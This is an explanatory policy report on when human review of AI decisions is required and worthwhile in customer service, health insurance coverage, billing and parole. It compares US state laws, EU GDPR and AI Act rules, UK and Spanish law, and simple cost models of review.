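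The airline should then write to the customers who got the wrong answer rather than wait for them to complain. To see whether the search missed anyone, it can check a random sample of 300 chats that the search did not pick out. If none contains the false promise, then probably no more than 1 percent of all the chats left out do. If 200,000 chats were left out, the search could still have missed up to 2,000 customers, so a wider search might be worthwhile.

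Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, suggested at the August meeting that a chatbot's false answer is fundamentally correctable because someone at the insurer can provide the right information. The insurer can do that only if it learns of the error in time and knows whom to contact. A patient who has already gone without treatment, or a customer who has missed a deadline, needs more than a corrected answer.

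The correction also has to reach every copy of the error. If a probation officer fixes the summary that says Daniel was drinking but nobody corrects the risk assessment and parole report that relied on it, the board will still read that he relapsed.

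## Which laws require a person to decide?

In California, only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. In the European Union, a company needs a specific legal ground to let a machine alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. Most newer US laws on AI in health insurance also require a person to take part in a denial, but few specify what that person must read. Laws that let customers insist on reaching a person are only beginning to take effect, and New York's proposed ban on AI in parole decisions appears to be stuck in committee.

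### Five kinds of rule and one denial

Suppose Elena, 58, is in a rehabilitation facility after a stroke. Her insurer uses a language model to review her records. The model misses a therapist's note that she has just begun to walk with a frame, and it recommends ending her coverage on Friday for lack of improvement. The next step depends on which kind of rule applies.

1. Under a disclosure rule, the insurer must tell Elena, her doctor or a regulator that it used AI. Coverage still ends on Friday, though the notice may prompt her doctor to ask what the software read.
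2. A right to reach a person gives Elena somebody to call. This helps if the employee can reopen the case, but not if he can only repeat the denial.
3. If AI may not be the sole basis of a denial, a person has to contribute something. An employee who reads the model's summary and agrees with it may be enough, and the summary doesn't mention the note.
4. If the law requires independent judgment by a qualified person, a doctor has to reach her own conclusion. She will probably notice that Elena is walking if she opens the therapist's notes, but not every such law makes her open them.
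5. If the law bans AI from denials, a clinician reads the file without the model's recommendation. He may still miss one line in 200 pages. If the ban also covered approvals, patients with simple requests would wait longer.

### How the US state laws differ

KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. Georgia and Iowa have since added their own. The wording of these laws varies more than news reports suggest.

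| Law | What it requires for a denial | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | A competent clinician decides; software may not deny, delay or modify care | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the denial, even partly | September 2025 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A clinician decides after reviewing three kinds of information | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgment | After 30 June 2026 |
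| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis | 1 July 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 (downcoding) | A person reviews the medical record first | Enacted March 2026; Indiana laws usually start on 1 July |
| Utah SB 319 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A clinical peer takes part in the review | 1 January 2027 |

California combines the fourth and fifth kinds of rule. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes this as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denial, which understates the restriction. The clinician who decides must be competent in the specific medical issue and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation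 and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also give Elena's doctor that clinician's name and direct phone number.

California insurers may not use a tool that bases its determination "solely on a group dataset". An insurer might break that rule if it estimated Elena's stay only by comparing her with similar patients, as nH Predict allegedly does.

Texas has the strictest wording. The American Medical Association quotes the state's law as barring an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly". If a doctor follows a model's recommendation, the model has arguably made part of the decision. But Texas still allows AI for administrative support, which an insurer could say includes summarising Elena's records.

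The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a medical director to review each denial individually, and the director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The version passed by the Arizona House opened with a flat ban on using AI to deny a claim, but the final law doesn't mention AI. The final rule may be better because it applies equally to a language model, a list of codes and a nurse's advice. An insurer with a system like Cigna's PxDx couldn't escape it by arguing that the system isn't AI. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Utah's law uses nearly the same words and also requires insurers, from January 2027, to tell the state insurance department and explain on their websites how they use AI to review requests.

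A ban on AI as the "sole basis" of a denial is weak by itself, because an insurer can say it also relied on an employee's agreement with the model's output. Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) uses this wording for decisions to deny, delay or downgrade a request. But Iowa also requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make the denial, and the review organisation must tell the requesting doctor in writing what that person's qualifications are.

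An earlier draft of the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) said AI could not be the "sole basis" of a denial. The version lawmakers passed bars AI from issuing a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", and from ever overriding that peer's judgment. This wording is clearer about when the review must happen but vague about how much the peer must do. A doctor who answers one question about the patient has arguably participated. State senator Kay Kirkpatrick, the doctor who sponsored the bill, summed it up as "there has to be a human in the process", according to WGAU's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*.

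Washington specifies the reviewer's work more fully. As in California, the reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were made with the help of AI, but these figures will not show how many of the denials were wrong.

Under Indiana's downcoding law, an insurer may not use an automated tool as the sole basis for lowering a code on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor has first reviewed the patient's medical record, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The reviewer need not be a clinician. The rule addresses the main weakness of downcoding from the claim alone. But an insurer might argue that the rule doesn't apply when it lowers a code because the visit was simple rather than because the care was unnecessary.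 Indiana also prohibits a doctor's office from using AI to submit a claim that nobody involved in preparing it has reviewed.

#### What counts as review?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that these laws will change much. He told KFF Health News (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*) that most of the state bills he had seen require a person to sign off without specifying what that means, and that people tend to start approving whatever the computer suggests. His criticism fits Iowa and Georgia better than California and Washington, which list what the reviewer must consider. None of the eight laws in the table appears to set a minimum time per case or a maximum error rate. California and Washington come closest, because both require periodic reviews of a tool's accuracy and outcomes.

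Insurers object to having to follow different rules in each state. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, said that time spent on compliance takes away from getting patients the right care. Following different rules does create extra work for a company operating in 20 states. But Cigna's chief executive told members of Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and if that is true, Cigna should find it easy to comply with a ban on AI denials.

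Most of these laws have a larger gap because they cover only denials based on medical necessity. KFF notes that they don't necessarily apply when an insurer denies a claim because the plan excludes the service. Few in-network denials in HealthCare.gov plans are based on medical necessity, so the laws probably don't cover most claim denials in that market.

### Patients whom state laws don't protect

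Most workers with insurance from an employer are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. A federal law called ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance law, probably including the state AI rules. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means when software does part of the review. Elena could therefore have California's protection or almost none, depending on whether her plan is self-insured.

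Medicare Advantage has its own rules, because federal law overrides most state law there. A rule that took effect in January 2024, after Gene Lokken's death, requires an insurer to base a decision about medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial. Medicare officials later applied this to a case very close to nH Predict. Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) explains that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

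In November 2024 the Biden administration proposed a further requirement that insurers provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. The Trump administration left it out of the final rule in April 2025. For Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make a managed-care denial, but they don't mention AI. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. The pledge is voluntary, so a patient probably can't enforce it unless her plan documents repeat it.

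### The bills that failed in Oklahoma and Florida

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have let an insurer use AI as long as a "qualified human professional" reviewed each denial before it became final. The bill did not require the reviewer to use independent judgment, so the reviewer could have relied entirely on the model's output. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) records that the House moved the bill to its rules committee on 11 February and shows no vote. The National Law Review still called it pending on 2 July, but it has almost certainly failed, because the regular session ended in May and unfinished bills don't carry over to the legislature that voters elect in November. According to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), nearly all of the state's AI bills failed this year.

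In Florida, House Bill 527 had much more support. It would have required a qualified person to review each denied claim independently, apply the policy's terms and confirm any AI recommendation, according to the *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) by AIF, a business lobby that opposed the bill. WUSF reported in *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) that insurance groups also opposed it, while hospitals and doctors backed it.

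The Florida House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March. Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), the official record, shows that the bill reached the Senate the same day and died in the rules committee on 13 March. The senators never voted on it, and the record gives no reason. A similar Senate bill died in another committee.

The late arrival and the insurers' opposition are more likely causes of HB 527's failure than deference to President Trump, who opposes state regulation of AI, though nobody has shown which mattered. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, said that Washington should handle AI policy, according to CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures*. But he was talking about a different AI bill, and his own chamber had passed HB 527 unanimously. The Senate later voted 37 to 1 for that other bill, so it wasn't opposed to all state rules on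 AI.

### Can the federal government override these laws?

Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws. Congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. He also used the order to threaten to withhold some federal funding, including money for broadband. The administration has since published a framework asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. Members of both parties heavily criticized a bipartisan draft House bill in June 2026.

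As of June, the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money under the order, according to High Plains Public Radio. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that Congress had stalled while states were passing more AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress and that a legal challenge to the order "would be very likely to succeed". The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* makes the same argument but adds that the threat of a federal lawsuit still puts pressure on states.

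Congress could override state insurance laws, but it would probably have to do so explicitly. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal law doesn't displace a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The White House has said it won't target state laws that protect consumers. A rule about who may deny a patient's care looks like consumer protection, but the administration hasn't said whether it agrees, and KFF warns that a broad override could nullify such rules.

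### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 to companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A chatbot's refusal of a €10 refund probably isn't significant enough, but ending someone's rehabilitation would be.

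An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a health insurer would usually need explicit consent or a law passed for an important public purpose.

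In a judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which was to have one firm compute a score and another firm's employee formally make the decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the bank had made the decision.

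The court's reasoning had three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning and can include computing a score.
2. SCHUFA computed the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the woman significantly by itself.
3. If only the bank's refusal counted, nobody would have to explain the score. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had computed it, and SCHUFA would not be the one deciding.

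A score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court left German judges to decide whether national law allowed SCHUFA's scoring under one of the exceptions.

By the same reasoning, if a European insurer bought predictions of how long patients would stay and nearly always followed them, the prediction itself might count as the decision, even if a doctor signed every letter. No ruling has yet gone that far. The judgment also doesn't define how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it, and a high rate of agreement would be poor evidence by itself, as the Dane County bail trial showed. A court would learn more by comparing the decisions employees make with the score to those they make without it.

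Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud, and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the employees' involvement little more than symbolic and treated several of the deactivations as automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that a person can demand an explanation of how a system actually used her data. The agency can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets, and a court or regulator has to weigh its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation. Glenn Rodriguez had no such right in New York and could not find out how much a wrong answer had changed his COMPAS score.

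### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The list covers the four fields unevenly.

| Field | High-risk | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | – | Ordinary support chatbots |
| Billing | Credit scoring; public bodies' decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits | Medical coding, disputed charges, detection of financial fraud |
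| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Private insurers' claims handling, as the list is worded; motor and home insurance |
| Parole | Assessing the risk of reoffending; helping courts apply the law | Narrow or preparatory tasks that don't profile anyone |

Surprisingly, the Act omits claims handling. It covers the model that sets Elena's premium, but apparently not the one that recommends ending her care, unless a public body is deciding whether she qualifies for a service. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the decision to end her care.

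The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, because such software doesn't meet its definition of AI. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, a use on the high-risk list, but its averaging formula probably wouldn't have counted as AI. A code list like Cigna's PxDx probably wouldn't either.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires the developer to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties match many of the recommendations drawn from the experiments on human review. In these four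 fields, the Act requires that somebody competent can step in, but not that a person decides each case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already in use when the duties begin to apply will remain exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must eventually comply.

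Two other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban was probably not aimed at parole scores that support a human assessment of a convicted person's record. Since August 2026, chatbot developers have also had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Cursor's support bot, "Sam", would need a label in Europe today, but the label would not have corrected its false answer about the login policy.

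### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. The EU forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive categories, so the change matters more to a bank's customers than to patients.

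The Act also defines "solely automated" better than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation has to consider how far profiling produced the result. Approving a batch of refusals without opening them should not count as meaningful involvement. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

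A parallel rule covers criminal justice bodies and would apply if software alone decided to send someone back to prison. It would be little help to Daniel, whose phone call to his sister was left out of a probation summary, because a person wrote the report and a board made the decision.

### A right to reach a person in customer service

Spain's Law 10/2025 is the clearest example. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water, telecoms and transport. They may not offer only automated service, and they must connect customers to a person on request. The law also sets a general target of answering 95 percent of calls within three minutes. Without that target, a company could meet the requirement while leaving customers on hold for an hour. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so there is no record yet of how well the law works.

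An EU directive gives a narrower right to people buying financial services online. Since June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

The United States has no general right to a human decision. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a human agent in the United States on request. Its main purpose is to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and its penalties include the loss of federal grants. It does not appear to have got beyond committee.

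State laws focus more on disclosure. High Plains Public Radio lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that restricted chatbots in 2026, often to protect children. Colorado also passed a law in May that requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about them in fields such as banking and housing.

Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Jake Moffatt also spoke to an Air Canada employee, who apparently did not mention the rule the chatbot got wrong. A right to reach a person helps most when that person can see the chat, knows the policy and can fix the mistake.

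### New York's parole bills

Two New York bills with the same text are both titled *An Act to amend the executive law and the correction law* (2026). The Assembly bill, A11320, is dated 11 May, and the Senate bill, S10349, is dated 14 May. They would forbid the state corrections department to use AI in the parole process to assess a prisoner's risk and rehabilitation, determine who may be released, or set the level of supervision after release. The department also could not use AI to write a prisoner's treatment and training plan.

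The bills went to the committees that handle corrections, and there is no sign that either has left. New York's regular session ended in June. The bills remain formally pending until the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative term ends and they lapse.

The bills would require the parole board to approve each release in writing, but they add no such requirement for decisions to keep someone in prison. They don't mention COMPAS, and whether the ban would cover it depends on three definitions taken from the state's general business law and technology law. If a language model summarised a prisoner's file before the hearing, lawyers could argue about whether the department had used the model "in determining" who may be released.

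A ban would also remove any benefit from a good prediction. Laqueur and Copus's study suggests that New York's board was refusing parole to many low-risk men even without a language model. Louisiana takes the opposite approach to a ban, with a law that makes a score binding on its board.

The EU's GDPR doesn't cover criminal justice, but a separate EU directive forbids solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Once the AI Act's delayed duties apply, developers and prison authorities will also have to provide human oversight of software that assesses the risk of reoffending.

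### Has anyone enforced these rules?

No regulator appears to have published a penalty under any of the US state provisions on AI in coverage decisions. Most are too new for that. Washington's, Arizona's and Iowa's laws have been in force for about three or four months, and Utah's and Georgia's don't start until January 2027. California's has applied since January 2025 and allows the regulator to impose a penalty for each failure, so the lack of published penalties there is more notable. It could mean that insurers comply, or that nobody has checked closely. An insurer can name a clinician for every denial, so a regulator would need records of what the clinician opened, and for how long, to tell whether they reviewed the case or only signed the denial.

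Authorities have had more success with older laws that don't mention AI. Maryland's order against Cigna's automatic downcoding relied on ordinary rules about disputing claims. The Department of Labor relied on ERISA's claims rules and the duty to act in members' interests in the bulk-denial case it settled.

European regulators have started to fine companies over automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of about €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. The authority fined the company for not properly explaining the refusals when customers asked.

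## When is human review worth its cost and delay?

Human review is worthwhile when the harm from the errors it prevents outweighs the expense of reviewers and the delay for everyone who waits. By that standard, reviewing a $20 refund wastes money, but reviewing a denied hospital stay is usually worthwhile. We can't use this standard alone for parole cases or some medical denials, because a person may be entitled to a hearing however accurate the software is.

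### Who wants review, and why

Doctors want a qualified clinician to review every denial, but they also complain about the wait. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, published in May 2026, only 24 percent said that suitably qualified clinicians consistently review denials, as insurers had pledged in 2025. Ninety-five percent said that prior authorization delays necessary care, and 26 percent said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission, permanent impairment or death. These are doctors' own accounts, and the 26 percent is a share of doctors, not of patients. Much of the delay also came from people rather than software. CAQH (2025), which tracks the cost of US healthcare administration, found that medical insurers handled only 40 percent of prior authorizations fully electronically.

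Insurers reply that a patient who clearly qualifies gains nothing by waiting for human review. AHIP (2025), their trade association, promises that in 2027 its members will issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time if the paperwork is complete. AJMC's *FAQ* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean 80 percent of all requests will be approved instantly. Humana's chief executive says the company already processes 95 percent of requests within 24 hours, according to SmartBrief's *AHIP26*.

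*Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, from the patients' rights lawyers at the National Health Law Program, objects that insurers haven't clearly defined "real time" and that their target for real-time approvals rewards haste over individual review. It cites a former Cigna medical director who said her superiors were "more concerned about being fast than being right." The target covers only approvals, and the objection is stronger for denials because, the National Health Law Program also argues, automation harms people who already lack protection against decisions they can't easily challenge.

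Hillary Cassel sponsored, on behalf of policyholders, Florida's failed bill on human review of denials. According to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, industry representatives answered that insurers remain legally responsible whether or not they use AI. That reassures customers only if they can enforce the responsibility. But *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* (Wilson, 2025) reports that AHIP has cautioned against letting individuals sue under AI rules.

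Customer-service firms worry about cost. Gartner (2026), which sells advice on customer service, predicts that rules guaranteeing access to a person will raise the number of contacts handled by staff by 30 percent by 2028. Companies would have to keep or rehire employees, or customers could face long waits. But Gartner also expects AI to cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. If so, replacing people would save less than companies hope. Gartner (2025) had forecast that no Fortune 500 company would fully eliminate human customer service by 2028.

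Governments make the plainest argument, that they don't have enough staff. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a probation service under strain just as the Sentencing Act 2026 increases the use of community sentences. If software writes the notes, officers can spend more time with the people they supervise. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues doubt that this will always work, since taking notes by hand may help an officer build a relationship.

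Any case for human review must also account for how often people are wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI released results in which physicians, without knowing who wrote each answer, rated about a fifth to a quarter of GPT-5.6's answers flawless, compared with about 10 percent of physicians' answers. These results are the company's own and don't concern coverage decisions. Recamara (2026), in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, also reports the investor Mark Cuban's reply that a better diagnosis doesn't help a patient whose insurer then rejects the claim.

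### A simple cost test

As before, e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If either kind of error costs L and a review costs r, review pays when

(ec − (1 − e)f)L > r.

The bracketed term is the net share of cases that review corrects. If e = 5 percent, c = 40 percent and f = 1 percent, it is 2 − 0.95 = 1.05 percent. At $10 each, 10,000 reviews cost $100,000 and remove a net 105 errors, so review is worth its cost only if L exceeds about $950.

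Ten dollars is a plausible cost for a quick human check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes, in a simulation of US food aid, that each check takes five to ten minutes at $40 an hour, or $3.33 to $6.67. Having a doctor read a long medical record will cost far more.

Reviewing a $20 refund costs $10 and has an expected benefit of 21 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $1. The company would do better to pay small refunds automatically, up to a yearly limit per customer.

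Suppose an insurer denies a hospital stay worth $30,000, and a proper review costs $150. In the earlier example, the model was right on 95 percent of coverage requests, but 32 percent of its denials were wrong. With that error rate and the same reviewer, the term in brackets is about 12 percent, so the review is worth about $3,600.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If c is in that range, the $950 threshold rises to between $1,400 and $3,300.

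Reviewers' false alarms matter even more. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, reports that experts caught 44 percent of planted errors but also objected to 10 percent of correct outputs. If claims reviewers had the same rates and their department acted on every objection, review would reduce errors only if the model was wrong in more than 18.5 percent of cases.

r should also include the cost of delay. If review adds a day's wait that costs each patient $40, r rises from $10 to $50 and the threshold rises to about $4,800. All 10,000 patients wait, although review corrects a net total of only 105 cases.

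The test also adds up costs that fall on different people. An insurer pays for the review, but the patient bears most of the loss from a wrong denial, so an insurer that considers only its own money will review too little. Making review cheaper also carries a risk. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* warns that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" by making prior authorization cheaper to run. An insurer that can check requests cheaply has less reason to limit how many it demands, but the doctor still has to prepare each one. The physicians in the AMA survey averaged 40 requests and 13 hours of physician and staff time a week, or about 20 minutes per request.

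### Where the test fails

Nobody can put a convincing price on two extra years in prison or on losing the ability to walk. A very large L would justify almost any review if the bracket were positive, but when e is 1 percent the bracket is negative, and a larger L makes review look worse. A parole board that followed the test would then stop hearing prisoners because so much is at stake.

The test also lets errors cancel out. A company that overpays one customer by $20 and underpays another can correct both payments later, but a parole board can't make up for holding one man too long by releasing another too early, and an insurer that approves a stroke patient's therapy late can't restore the weeks when it would have helped most.

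An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system is wrong for 3 percent of 9,000 people who speak English fluently and 23 percent of 1,000 who don't. Its overall error rate is 5 percent. With a $10 review, the threshold is about $4,300 for the first group and $120 for the second, so a single rule based on the average suits neither group.

A person may also have a right to a hearing, however accurate decisions are on average. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because a family that depends on them can't wait for a later correction. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), it required hearings when a state revokes someone's parole. Prisoners being considered for parole have a weaker legal claim to a hearing.

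The court has also used something close to the cost test. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of an extra safeguard and the burden on the government. In that case, the court let officials stop disability benefits without first holding a hearing, partly because those benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need.

The moral case for a hearing goes further than the legal one. Louisiana's board might have refused Calvin Alexander parole even without his TIGER score, but at a hearing he could have explained his decades-old parole violations, and the board would have had to consider him as he was at 70. However, a prisoner who waits six months for a hearing spends those months in prison.

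### Six alternatives to reviewing everything

| Design | Errors it misses | Who bears the burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval, human denial | Wrong approvals | Whoever funds the payments |
| Review of uncertain or high-stakes cases | Confident mistakes; errors that leave no trace in the file | People with unusual records, who wait more often |
| Random checks | Most individual errors | People outside the sample |
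| Fast appeal, benefit continued | Wrong denials that nobody contests; wrong approvals | The payer, or the person if she loses and must repay |
| Liability for the deployer | Errors that nobody discovers or can prove | The injured person, who has to claim |
| Ban | Human errors | Applicants who wait longer, and the staff |

According to HealthLeaders, insurers that signed the 2025 pledge agreed to use AI only to speed up approvals. AI then approves clear cases immediately, and human reviewers concentrate on deciding denials.

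This design can also let wrongful payments through. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 requests did not qualify, and the model approved 50 of those 1,000. Suppose doctors' software adapts its wording to what the model accepts, and the model approves 300 instead. At $5,000 each, wrongful payments rise from $250,000 to $1.5 million. Patients have no reason to complain about these errors, so an insurer that uses this design needs to check a sample of its approvals.

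Chohlas-Wood's simulation gives the most detailed costs of selective review. From October 2027, US states with error rates of 6 percent or more in food-aid spending must pay part of the benefits themselves. The simulation compares two ways to choose what staff check before payment. A risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error but doesn't locate it, while a language model would flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

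Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80 percent of flags are real and that staff correct 80 percent of the real ones in five minutes each. Each corrected error then costs about $5. An ordinary check takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time when there is an error. If one checked section in ten contains an error, each correction costs about $133.

Combining flags with risk scores brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. At the median, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination. But the comparison's assumptions favour the flags, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag these errors this reliably. The model also can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

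Selective review works only if the software can flag its doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent. At $10 per review, that difference would cost $960,000 for every million cases.

Random checks cost little because reviewers look at few cases, so they leave most errors uncorrected. If reviewers check 2 percent of cases and catch 40 percent of the errors in them, they correct about 0.8 percent of all errors. An agency would use random checks to estimate how often its system fails or to discourage fraud.

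A fast appeal protects people best when the benefit continues during the appeal. Suppose a nursing stay costs $600 a day and an appeal takes three days. Continuing coverage loses the insurer $1,800 if the denial was right, but if it was wrong, the patient keeps three days of therapy that no refund could replace. Medicaid patients can often keep an existing service while they appeal, but they may have to repay the cost if they lose, which could deter the poorest from trying.

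Liability gives the company a reason to care about the loss L. If only one injured customer in ten makes a successful claim, the company expects to pay a tenth of the loss, and its threshold for review rises from $950 to about $9,500. Courts or lawmakers could offset this with larger awards, though the company might then stop offering the service or refuse doubtful cases. In employer health plans, ERISA usually limits a patient who wins in court to the benefit the plan owed, so a wrongful denial can cost the insurer little more than paying the claim would have.

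Banning the machine replaces its errors with people's. If the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases and people in 8 percent, a ban adds 300 errors per 10,000 cases and delays decisions. A ban makes more sense where nobody can measure the machine's error rate. Parole comes close to that, because boards can see whether someone reoffends on parole only if they release that person (the selective labels problem).

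### What changes as models improve

Better models make a reviewer's job harder because their errors are rarer and so easier to miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote made this worse, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, the majority will probably miss it too.

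Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20 percent in the real work but raised it to 50 percent in the practice items that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work.

Paying reviewers for accuracy motivates them less when the machine is rarely wrong. Suppose an employer pays reviewers $1 for each correct final answer. If the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases, perfect checking earns a reviewer at most 5 cents more per case than accepting everything. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it earns at most half a cent more. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that with such simple payments, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. With more elaborate payments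 based only on accuracy, the cost also grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The proposed solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 2 percent of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns $5, a reviewer who catches them all earns an average bonus of 10 cents a case, however good the machine becomes. The proof assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. That is too cynical about many doctors and probation officers, though a tired professional may behave much the same way.

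Some of the gain from a better model can disappear if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 5 to 3 percent, but reviewers who used to catch 40 percent of errors now catch none. If reviewers introduce no errors of their own, 3 percent of final decisions are wrong both before and after the change. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a related problem, in which workers misjudge how capable the AI is and adjust their effort to match.

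The number of decisions may grow faster than the error rate falls. A system that makes a million decisions at a 5 percent error rate produces 50,000 errors, while one that makes 20 million at 0.5 percent produces 100,000. CAQH reports that medical administrative transactions rose 10 percent in the latest year, to 68.8 billion, but AHIP reports 11 percent fewer prior authorizations over the past year.

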